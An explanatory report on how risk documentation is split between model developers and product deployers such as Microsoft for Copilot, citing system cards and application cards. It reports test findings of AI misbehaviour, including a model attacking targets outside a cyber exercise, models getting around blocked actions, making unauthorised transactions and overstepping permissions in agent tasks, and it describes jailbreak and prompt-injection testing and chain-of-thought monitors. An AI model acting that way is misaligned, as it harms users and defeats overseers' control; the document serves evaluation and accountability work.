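# Risk documentation of products built on other companies' AI models

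## Models, products and the documents that describe them

Many AI products that people use at work run on a model that another company trained. For example, Microsoft designs and sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic generate much of its output. Risk documentation is the published or privately shared writing on what an AI model or product can do wrong, how it was tested for those failures and what limits the harm. For a product like Copilot, this documentation comes from at least two companies, because the company that tests the product did not train the model, and the model's developer trained it without knowing most of the products that would later use it.

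The question is which risks each company can see, which it can test and which it documents. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brown (2023) warned that some firms selling directly to customers will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Those firms need information from the companies above them in the supply chain and a way to report problems to them.

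### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks Copilot in Word to summarise a dispute with a supplier. The employee writes this instruction, called the prompt, and can often choose the model too. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reached Copilot in November 2026, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) invited users to match the model to the task, choosing from those their organisation's administrators had made available.

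Before Copilot passes a prompt to the model, it looks for relevant material and adds what it finds, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists three sources: the user's work data, the web, and anything the user attaches. Copilot searches work data through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's emails, chats, files and calendars. In the insurer's case, it might add the supply contract and a dozen emails.

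Microsoft and the insurer share control over this step. Microsoft built the search and restricts it to material that the signed-in user already has permission to open, but the insurer sets those permissions. If the insurer has left a salary spreadsheet open to all staff, Copilot can use it to answer any of them. Microsoft also writes a metaprompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, which might, for example, tell it to answer in the user's language.

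Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to a large language model, whose developer shaped its behaviour in training months earlier. A different company may run the model. Microsoft used to tell customers that every OpenAI model in Copilot ran in Microsoft's own Azure cloud and that OpenAI was outside the boundary within which Microsoft processes customer data. Berry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* that this changed in June 2026, when Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor, meaning an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Azure stayed the default, but requests could now also go to machines that OpenAI operates.

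Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) describes the setting that administrators would use to control this change. The setting appeared on 9 July, turned off, and was to turn on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers unless an administrator had chosen "No users". GPT-5.6, the first model offered through OpenAI as a subprocessor, was also to run on Azure, so two colleagues using the same model could be sending their prompts to different companies' machines.

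Anthropic had taken the same role in January. Microsoft turned Anthropic's Claude models on by default for most commercial customers but left them off in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway and Switzerland. At the time, the models ran outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data within the region. In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the models would move inside the boundary. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will turn them on by default on 9 December 2026 unless an administrator has disabled the setting.

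The model's answer goes back to Microsoft's software before the employee sees it. According to Microsoft, Copilot may consult Microsoft Graph again and then runs security, privacy and compliance checks. It also applies classifiers, programs that flag text about subjects such as violence or self-harm. When they flag something, Copilot may withhold the answer or steer the employee to another subject. Microsoft controls these filters, though customers have some settings of their own in Copilot Chat. Finally, the reply appears in Word, and Microsoft advises the employee to verify it.

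Researcher, a Copilot tool for longer reports, can write a draft with one model and then, according to Microsoft, use a second model to revise it for completeness and structure. Other requests never reach an outside developer's model. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that Microsoft had begun routing some features to its in-house MAI models. Copilot therefore uses a changing set of models, and anyone who wants to look up the tests on the model that wrote a particular answer first has to find out which model it was.

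### The parties and what they are called

The *model developer* is the company that trains a general-purpose model and licenses access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic are model developers, and so is Microsoft, with its MAI models. A model developer knows what went into the training and can test the model directly, but it learns much less about what happens inside other companies' products. Microsoft's contracts allow a subprocessor to use customer data only for the services Microsoft has engaged it to provide, and Microsoft does not let OpenAI or Anthropic train their foundation models on Copilot data. Anthropic may process the insurer's prompt on its own systems but have no right to study it for research.

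A *model host* is a cloud platform, such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock, that sells access to its own or other companies' models. A host does not necessarily vouch for the models it offers. In a 2024 version of *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, Microsoft committed to running the infrastructure for one class of hosted models, but left the model's licence to determine the provider's accountability for the model and its outputs.

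Microsoft distinguishes three arrangements for the AI models in its products. It may host the model itself, in which case the data stays with Microsoft. It may use a subprocessor, under Microsoft's data protection contract. Or an "independent processor" may deal with the customer under its own terms, outside that contract, and only if an administrator has turned it on. These categories show who handles the data and under which contract, but not who has tested the model or for what. Microsoft says it applies its own safety evaluations across the AI services in its products, and that an outside developer's evaluations may apply as well.

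The *product deployer* builds a product on another company's model and offers it under its own name. Microsoft is the product deployer for Copilot. It picks the models, writes the metaprompt, builds the search and the filters, and is the only party that can test all of these together before release. After release, even Microsoft has a limited view of how Copilot is used. In an older version of its privacy documentation, Microsoft described abuse monitoring that runs in real time and gives the company no standing access to customers' data. Microsoft had also opted Copilot out of the human content review that Azure OpenAI offers.

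A *business customer* is the organisation that buys the product and sets it up for its staff or clients, here the insurer. It decides who can open which files, which outside models are turned on, and which tasks staff may use the product for. The *end user* is the person who types the prompt. End users create risks that companies upstream can't remove through testing. For example, Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) reports that Microsoft has merged its consumer and work Copilot apps into one that holds both a personal and a work account, which makes it easier to paste company material into the wrong chat.

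The same chain exists outside office software. Brown describes a firm whose tool checks lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The firm buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments, and sells the combined product to a hospital. The voice company is a model developer, the firm is a product deployer, and the hospital is a business customer. The patient has the most to lose if the tool fails, but has none of these roles and may never use it.

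The word "deployer" has two meanings. In much of the industry, it means the company that puts a model into a product. The EU's AI Act calls that company the "provider" of an AI system and uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system in its work. Microsoft is Copilot's deployer in the first sense, while an insurer that uses Copilot is its deployer in the second. Microsoft's own usage is close to the second, since its advice to "deployers" of Copilot concerns usage reports and dashboards that a customer's administrators and managers would open. A rule that "the deployer must monitor the system" can therefore apply to either company, depending on who wrote it. From here on, "product deployer" means the company that sells the product and "business customer" means the one that buys it. The exact legal definitions come later, in the discussion of the law.

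### The documents

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and which safeguards the developer added. Anyone can read it, including companies deciding whether to build on the model. Companies also rely on it after they deploy a product. For example, Microsoft refers Copilot customers to Anthropic's system card for the known limitations of Claude.

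The *usage policy* is a contract document in which the model developer sets out what others may build or do with its model. It is addressed first to the companies that license access. Product deployers write their own rules for their customers. In a 2024 version of its terms, for example, Microsoft prohibited customers from using its online services to break the law or spread malware, and from trying to get around the restrictions in a metaprompt.

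Microsoft wrote *transparency notes* to explain to customers and users how an AI product works, what its limits are and what safeguards surround it. It retired the note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on 17 February 2026 and moved the contents into an *application card*. Application cards cover an application's intended uses, capabilities and limitations, along with the choices that affect how it behaves. They are for people who evaluate, set up or use the application, and customers may share them with others it affects. *Platform cards* serve the same purpose for services that developers build on. Some transparency notes remain in use, and the Copilot card still refers readers to the one for Azure OpenAI.

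The business customer also has to write a document, the *data protection impact assessment*. It sets out how an organisation will use personal data, what could go wrong for the people concerned and what the organisation will do about it. EU data protection law requires one before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. It is usually an internal document, though a regulator can ask to see it. The customer has to rely on others for many of the facts in it. In *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*, a consultant warned Copilot customers that an assessment with no mention of Anthropic had been incomplete since January 2026. A consultant's blog is weak evidence of how a regulator would react, but the consultant is right that a customer's assessment can go out of date because Microsoft changed suppliers.

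A *security certificate* is issued by an independent assessor or a public authority outside the chain, and confirms that a service meets a named security standard. Its readers are mostly buyers and their security staff. Certification can determine whether a product is on sale at all. In early 2026 Microsoft did not offer Claude in its US government clouds because the models had no certification under FedRAMP, the federal government's security programme for cloud services. A certificate of this kind covers the protection of systems and data, not whether a model invents facts.

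### Three ways of building on a model

How far a model developer's documents still apply to a finished product depends on what the product deployer did with the model.

The simplest option is to call the model unchanged. The product sends text to the model through an API, a connection between two programs, and gets text back. The system card describes the model the product uses, since the developer tested that same model, but it does not cover the text the product adds to the prompt. The developer's tests did not include Copilot's metaprompt or the insurer's emails, and a model that behaves well in tests without such text can behave differently when somebody else's documents fill most of its prompt.

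A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task or style. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the developer's test results describe a similar model rather than the one in use. The extra training can weaken safety behaviour even when nobody intended it. The company that fine-tunes the model is not always the product deployer. Microsoft, for example, sells a feature called Copilot Tuning, with which business customers fine-tune models on their own data. An insurer that uses it knows better than anyone else what went into the extra training.

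A company can also collect a large number of an existing model's answers and train a new, often smaller, model to produce similar ones, a method known as distillation. This usually requires the consent of the existing model's developer. Microsoft's 2024 terms, for instance, barred customers from scraping data from its online services or using the services to replicate product functionality, which seems to have ruled out collecting Copilot's answers to train a rival assistant.

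A company that trains a second model on the first model's answers becomes a model developer itself, and the first model's system card no longer describes the company's product. Some of the first model's errors and biases may carry over, while its tendency to refuse dangerous requests may not if the collected answers contained few refusals. It can be hard to tell from outside where one company's model ends and another's begins, as with Apple's models, which are based on Google's Gemini. The second model's developer can test it thoroughly, but does not know what data shaped the answers it was trained on unless the first developer discloses this.

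## What model developers give the companies that build on their models

A company that builds on another company's model without changing it starts with the developer's system card. To use the card's results, the company needs to know whether the developer tested the model alone, the model with filters and monitors around it, or the developer's own app. Recent cards contain results of all three kinds.

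### What the developers tested

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with what was then the company's most capable model, states for many of its tests which safeguards were on. OpenAI ran its main set of difficult conversations without "system-level safeguards", the filters and monitors that operate around the model. It also left these off when it tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. When it tested whether Astra misleads users about its work, it also left out the standing instructions that all of OpenAI's own products include to discourage this. OpenAI kept its teen protections on for the tests concerning users under 18.

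Test results without OpenAI's instructions are often more useful to a product deployer, whose product won't contain those instructions either. OpenAI reported results with and without them for one test, in which it placed its models in simulated workplace software, such as email and sales applications, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. It counted unwanted outcomes, such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. OpenAI ran the test first on the model alone and then with a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user. OpenAI's own users get this policy by default.

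| Model | Any unwanted outcome, model alone | Any unwanted outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, model alone | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |

OpenAI made these tasks deliberately hard, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use, but comparing the columns is still informative. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths, and a company that built on Sol without writing a similar policy would not get that reduction. Astra is more cautious by default, so a product built on it depends less on its deployer's instructions.

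The wording of a task can greatly affect how even Astra behaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a finished product, the product deployer writes much of the instructions.

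Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. When Anthropic released the previous generation, it assessed the alignment of Mythos 5, meaning whether it tends to deceive people or cooperate with misuse, and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but it doesn't tell a company building on Fable what its users will experience when one of the extra safeguards is triggered.

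A company that builds on a model could also misread its capability scores. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* mostly gives scores for Fable with its safeguards on, but the cybersecurity scores in Fable's column are for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers Mythos's advanced cyber capabilities to security teams that apply through a verification programme. A company that licenses Fable for a security product should therefore not expect the 76.3% that Mythos scored on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattack tasks.

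Google seems to follow a similar practice. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory and so a weak source, Google reported this model's cybersecurity scores "evaluated without guardrails". Developers have good reason to test this way, because guardrails might hide how dangerous a model could be. The scores estimate what someone misusing the model could do if the guardrails failed.

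Cards also go out of date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) dates from October. By 10 November, Google had opened a newer model to developers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came eleven weeks after the Astra card, and Copilot received GPT-6.2 the same month.

Even a card for the right model can change. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. It also updated several alignment tests, and the reported rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched. A product deployer that copies a figure into its own documentation therefore needs to note the card's date and, if it can, the model's version.

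### What the cards contain about other companies' products

A model's risks can depend heavily on the software around it, as one of OpenAI's own products shows. In late September OpenAI launched dots, agents that work continuously for a user across email, Slack and a browser. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already tested at length, but it tested the model again inside dots and added the results to the card. It also wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and sent them 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, so OpenAI changed the policy.

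The new tests also revealed a problem when dots worked through long sequences of tasks. OpenAI gave the agent a first task, five or ten related ones, and a final task, and often changed what it was allowed to do without announcing the change. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. A company building its own long-running agent on Astra could also find problems that don't appear in the main card.

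OpenAI does not appear to publish tests of this kind for other companies' products. The eight latest entries on its index page, *Deployment safety*, all concern its own models and products. Publishing them for other companies would be hard, because so many companies use its models and change their products so often. But if OpenAI thought Astra needed new tests in dots, it is hard to argue that Astra's card alone is enough for a product OpenAI has never seen.

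Much of the evidence in the card also comes from OpenAI's own products and staff. OpenAI measured factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. To estimate how often Astra misbehaves in coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI describes the result as a signal about internal risk "rather than as a direct measure of external deployment safety", because outside customers use the model differently. These coding tasks are even less representative of how an insurer's staff would use the model to ask questions about contracts.

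Model developers write to some extent for the companies that build products on their models. Google DeepMind said its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) included more about training data and intended uses than before, in the hope of helping developers build more responsibly. OpenAI's Astra card contains practical information for companies that use its API, mostly about which monitoring they get and how to identify their users.

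### Which safeguards travel with the model

Refusal training shapes the model's weights, so every company that licenses the model gets it, but its effectiveness varies by model. OpenAI tested three models against a fixed set of jailbreaks that sought help with severe biological harm. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of them, GPT-6 Sol 81.3%, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, 73.0%. A company that chooses Luna to save money will depend more on the filters around it.

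Some trained behaviour depends on information the product must supply. OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers and to be more careful with them about subjects such as eating disorders. The model is meant to apply these limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks, restricts some sensitive content and gives parents controls. If another company builds a homework app on Astra, the app gets a model with this training, but the company has to find out how old its users are and build its own break reminders and parental controls.

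A second group of safeguards runs on the developer's servers while the model is answering. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. If it does, another model examines the reply and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through. These filters target a narrow set of severe harms, so they won't detect that Copilot has misread the insurer's supply contract.

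An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why it matters whether a safeguard is in the model or around it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards. With the surrounding biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused one benchmark's requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester who used only the finished service would have missed the weakness.

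A product's safeguards could depend on which company runs the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and distinguishes between an "Anthropic managed" and a "Google managed" version on Google Cloud. Both versions have refusal training, but a classifier outside the model protects a product only if whoever runs the model also runs the classifier. A company that buys the model through a cloud platform to build a product therefore needs to ask which classifiers are in place.

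Even when the developer runs the model itself, protection can depend on which API a product uses. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that checks for signs that the model is acting outside its user's instructions, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete. The monitor covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, one of the two main ways for outside software to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not apply it to Astra in the older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI can still check each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't link them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

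Anthropic leaves some of the setup to the companies that build on its models. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, most Claude applications automatically pass it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic writes that companies using the API "must configure their settings" for this to happen. If they do, some answers in a product sold as running on Fable 5.2 will come from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which have their own test results.

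Other safeguards are part of the developer's own products, such as OpenAI's standard instructions against misleading users and its default confirmation policy. Codex also has Auto-review, which uses a second model to check certain risky commands before they run. Product deployers can build equivalents, but the test results for OpenAI's versions won't apply to those equivalents.

### Usage policies and contracts

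Usage policies require product deployers to add safeguards that the model and its filters can't provide. Anthropic's September 2025 policy set two requirements for companies that used Claude to advise consumers, or make decisions about them, in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance and employment. A qualified professional had to review the output first, and the company had to disclose its use of AI. Public-facing chatbots had to disclose that they were AI. Companies with products for minors had to add protections such as age checks and content filtering.

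OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited companies from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review. It also barred tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Under either policy, an insurer could have used a model to summarise a supplier dispute for its own staff, but an app that decided policyholders' claims would have needed a person to check its decisions. The developer can set such a rule, but usually only the company running the app knows whether that person reads the claims or approves the decisions without reading them.

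In 2025, both developers' business terms left the customer to judge whether the model's output was suitable for the customer's purpose. The terms also included an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer, mainly those over intellectual property. It would not have helped an insurer whose chatbot gave a policyholder the wrong advice.

The law firm A&O Shearman describes companies in this position as the "squeezed middle". Its *AI and accountability* (2025) explains that a product deployer's customers may demand firm commitments on copyright, privacy and the use of their data, but the deployer may not be able to get the same commitments from the model developer, or enough information to answer its customers and regulators. Openly available models can cause the same difficulty, since their licences may limit what the deployer's customers can do. A&O Shearman sells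 advice on such contracts, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but its description fits the terms above. It also notes that companies negotiate heavily over how much help the developer must give with legal compliance. A large buyer may therefore get help that a small one doesn't.

OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends testing an application against hostile users, having people review outputs where possible, and giving users a way to report problems. It also recommends that each request include a *safety identifier*, a code that distinguishes one end user from another without naming them. OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban accounts that show signs of dangerous misuse. If an app doesn't send identifiers, all its users may look like the same customer, and one person's attempts to build malware could put the whole app's access at risk. Identifiers let OpenAI act against that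 person and reduce "collateral harm to benign applications".

Some customers who pass a check can get different safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a security flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Google has an equivalent for cyber defenders, Fairwind. Two security products could therefore list the same model in their documentation but behave very differently.

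Developers also keep some safety information private. The safeguards section of OpenAI's Astra card summarizes an internal report, leaving out details that could help attackers. OpenAI shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outside experts, and told its hired jailbreak testers which safeguard layer had blocked a request. Ordinary API customers get the public summary, though the EU AI Act requires developers to provide certain further documents.

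### What the developer can see

Developers can monitor their models using information that product deployers can't see. OpenAI's new monitor reads Astra's chain of thought, the working notes that the model produces before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that monitors with access to these notes detected misbehaviour substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions. Outside companies may receive summaries of the notes, but not reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring that depends on them. Product deployers that do their own monitoring may therefore have to rely mostly on the model's actions.

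In other respects, the developer sees less. Prompts and answers pass through its systems, but they don't necessarily reveal who the user is, what the screen looks like or what the user does with the answer. If a model gave a sound general explanation of an insurance policy and the app displayed it as a decision on a claim, the text would look harmless to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Privacy commitments further limit what the developer can see. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. Some businesses instead have *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic plans to monitor these customers' use with a system that runs automated safety checks on data stored in their own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention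 and add the monitoring later. OpenAI still runs its misalignment monitor for customers with zero data retention, but it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

When a cloud platform runs the model, the developer may depend on that platform for any information about misuse. The company that deploys the product can see what its users do there but not what they do elsewhere. In its analysis of cyber threats, OpenAI warns that a person can combine individually harmless steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into an attack. Somebody could use one company's coding assistant to find a software flaw and another's to write the exploit. Neither company would see the whole attack, even if both products ran on Astra. OpenAI might, but only if it had kept enough data from both products to tell that the two users were the same person.

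## Microsoft's documentation of its Copilot products

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models but don't publish tests of Copilot, so business customers have to rely on Microsoft for evidence about the finished product. Microsoft's documents explain how Copilot works and how to use it carefully, but they contain almost no test results.

### From transparency notes to application cards

Microsoft announced its first transparency note for Copilot in Word, Excel and its other office apps on 3 September 2024. *Now available* (Summers, 2024) describes the note as a "simple, central document" on how the product uses language models and what its limits are. The note was also a step towards certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Summers also recommended it as a starting point for people learning how Copilot could "transform the way they work", so Microsoft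 had auditors and new users in mind as well as people worried about risk.

An application card replaced the note in February 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the company changed the format because regulation was changing, customers wanted concrete guidance on responsible use, and research with partners had suggested improvements. According to the report, Microsoft had published 20 application and platform cards since January, and the cards "reinforce shared responsibility between Microsoft and customers" by setting out what each side does.

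That purpose helps explain why so much of each card is advice to customers. Some of the advice covers things only the customer can do, such as deciding who in an insurance company may use an AI agent. But customers also need evidence about the product to do their share, and the cards contain much less evidence than advice.

A product family can have many cards. Microsoft lists eight for its security products, including separate ones for Security Copilot, Security Copilot's agents and the Copilot built into Defender, its threat detection software. For models it trains itself, such as the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft also publishes a model card and a summary of the training data, partly to comply with a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it mostly refers readers to those companies' documents.

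The card that replaced the transparency note in February was for "Microsoft 365 Copilot", but by August Microsoft (2026) was referring people with work accounts to a card for "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)". Other details of the February card, such as its list of models, may therefore have changed since.

### What the Microsoft 365 Copilot card contains

In the February card, Microsoft listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples of the models behind Copilot. It said it chooses models for each feature according to what the feature needs, such as speed or creativity, but it did not publish which models each feature uses. Someone who had asked Copilot in Word to summarise a document could not tell from the card which model had probably written the summary. Microsoft referred readers to the individual models' cards for information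 about training data.

The list of limitations begins with problems that most business software has. Copilot needs an internet connection, may not work well with other companies' apps, can be slow at busy times and takes some learning. Most of the risks specific to AI appear in one entry, on bias, stereotyping and "ungrounded" content, meaning statements the source material does not support. Microsoft says such content can appear despite OpenAI's and Anthropic's training and Microsoft's own controls. For more detail, it refers readers to its transparency note for Azure OpenAI and to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It does not link a system card for Opus 4.5, which is a different model with its own test results.

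Microsoft can reasonably refer readers to the developer for some limitations. Anthropic knows more than Microsoft about how Claude behaves when it isn't given any documents, and if Microsoft copied Anthropic's findings, it would have to keep the copy up to date. But many of Copilot's limitations depend on what Microsoft has built around the model. Microsoft's own transparency report says that with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, risk increasingly depends on how a company combines models, tools and permissions, and that evaluations of individual models are less effective at revealing problems in the whole system. By that reasoning, Sonnet's system card can't establish how reliably Copilot summarises a contract and a dozen emails.

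Microsoft does describe this risk in general terms. Copilot bases its answers on documents to make invented content less likely, but Microsoft warns that a summary may still include information that is not in any of the documents. Copilot adds references where possible so that the user can check its answers. The warning about summaries may be the most useful one in the card for the insurer, but it includes no estimate of how often the problem occurs.

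The guidance on important decisions is harder to follow. Under limitations, Microsoft advises customers to "avoid" uses that could significantly affect someone's access to insurance, credit, employment or healthcare. Further down, it advises them to "exercise caution" when they use Copilot for decisions in these areas, and to make sure the people affected can understand and appeal the decisions. An insurer could read the first passage as advice not to use Copilot to assess claims, and the second as advice on how to do it.

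The card refers customers to Microsoft's code of conduct for rules on permitted use. It does not mention the usage policies of OpenAI or Anthropic, whose 2025 versions required human review in some insurance uses. Microsoft's code may well contain equivalent rules, but a customer can't check that from the card.

### Nine risk tests without scores

Microsoft defines performance loosely. It broadly takes good performance to mean that Copilot "performs as users expect", because two people can disagree about whether the same answer is useful. This is sensible for the tone of an email, but whether a summary gives the right expiry date for a contract does not depend on the user's opinion.

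Microsoft tests accuracy using test sets that include factual questions, tasks that require reading several documents, summaries and typical office work. It scores the answers with a method called LLM-as-judge, in which a language model rates qualities such as whether the sources support the answers and whether the citations are relevant.

Microsoft separately lists nine risk and safety evaluations. Four cover content that is hateful or unfair, sexual, violent or related to self-harm. "Protected material" concerns text that may be under copyright, and "code vulnerability" concerns security flaws in code that Copilot writes. A "direct jailbreak" comes from the user, while an "indirect jailbreak" is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page that Copilot reads. "Ungrounded attributes" concerns unsupported conclusions about a person, for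 example about their emotional state.

For these tests, Microsoft used prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, then had language models and classifiers assess the answers, with manual testing "where needed". Microsoft describes good and bad results. In a good result, Copilot declines or redirects an unsafe request and does so consistently when the wording changes. But the card doesn't include the actual results, the number of prompts or the standard Copilot had to meet. It also doesn't identify which of Copilot's models Microsoft tested.

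Microsoft ran the evaluations with Copilot's safeguards on, whereas OpenAI leaves its surrounding filters off for many of the tests in its system cards. Microsoft's approach is closer to what customers experience, but it doesn't show whether a good result comes from the model itself or from filters that catch its mistakes. The difference matters when Microsoft replaces the model with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. Scores from before and after the change would show whether Copilot's filters had compensated for the drop in refusals.

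More detail about the judges would also be useful. Microsoft writes in its transparency report that its own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in LLM-as-judge evaluations and in common measures of red teaming, and that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. This doesn't mean that the Copilot tests are wrong. Microsoft has used the research to develop better evaluations. Its newer cards mention "human alignment", which presumably means checking automated ratings against people's judgements, but they don't include how often the two agreed.

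Microsoft doesn't explain in the card why it gives no scores. Microsoft changes Copilot regularly, so a score could soon be out of date, and a detailed list of failures might help attackers. OpenAI has the same problems with its own products but still published the results of simulated attacks on its dots agents. Microsoft could publish similar results for indirect jailbreaks without revealing the prompts.

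### Safeguards and advice to customers

The card's section on safeguards is longer than the one on tests. Microsoft describes the filters and standing instructions that operate on each request, as well as "prompt enrichment", in which a language model fills in details when a request is ambiguous. Images that users create with Designer's editing features carry a record of their origin. Users can rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and the customer's administrators can read the users' comments.

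The section does not describe a specific defence against indirect jailbreaks, even though Microsoft tested for them. The transparency report does describe "spotlighting", a technique that helps a model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text, along with classifiers that look for injected instructions and permissions that limit the damage if an attack succeeds. But the report covers the whole company, and a Copilot customer can't tell from the card which of these defences protect Word or Outlook.

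Microsoft is more specific about a feature that lets Copilot operate a browser or desktop for the user. It acknowledges that the feature can increase security and privacy risks. Administrators can turn it off or restrict which websites it may visit, and Microsoft recommends that they use these controls.

Some of Microsoft's advice to customers would make Copilot more useful but also expose it to more material. Microsoft suggests letting Copilot refer to the web and connecting more of the organisation's data, such as customer records, to the service Copilot searches. It notes that web queries go through Bing under different data-handling practices, but doesn't mention in this advice that each new source is another place where an attacker could hide instructions or where the customer may have set permissions too loosely.

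The card recommends three reports for monitoring after launch. One shows how many employees use Copilot, another shows managers its adoption and impact, and the third compares usage with business measures. This data could show an insurer that its staff write more reports with Copilot, but the insurer would have to check a sample itself to find out whether those reports contain more mistakes.

### Copilot Cowork

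Copilot Cowork is an agent within Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A user might ask it to find the overdue items in a supplier dispute, draft a letter, send it by email and book a meeting. Microsoft made Cowork generally available in June 2026 and published a separate card for it.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork is more specific about models than the February card for Copilot as a whole. It names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples, says that Anthropic provides them as a subprocessor, and refers readers to Anthropic's system cards for the known limitations of the models' output.

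Microsoft also adapted the tests to what Cowork does. The list again has nine risks, but "unauthorized action execution" replaces code vulnerability. Testers tried to manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people, acting without approval or bypassing a user's permissions. Microsoft also measured whether Cowork finished multi-step tasks and used the right recipients, dates and file names.

The card gives no scores for any of this. Microsoft adds in its transparency report that the results "showed a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but does not say what they were compared with. Cowork may have resisted more attacks than an earlier version or another agent, and may still have failed to resist many.

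Microsoft calls action approval Cowork's primary safety mechanism. Before Cowork sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or changes a file, it shows the user a preview and waits for approval. According to the card, this ensures that Cowork takes no irreversible action "without explicit human consent".

Exceptions weaken this protection. A user can choose "Don't ask again" for a type of action, which applies until the conversation ends. According to the transparency report, Cowork also needs no separate approval if the user gave permission in the original instructions. An employee who asks Cowork to write and send emails to 40 suppliers may therefore have approved all 40 without reading any. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, such as a weekly status report, but the card doesn't explain how approval works when nobody is at the computer.

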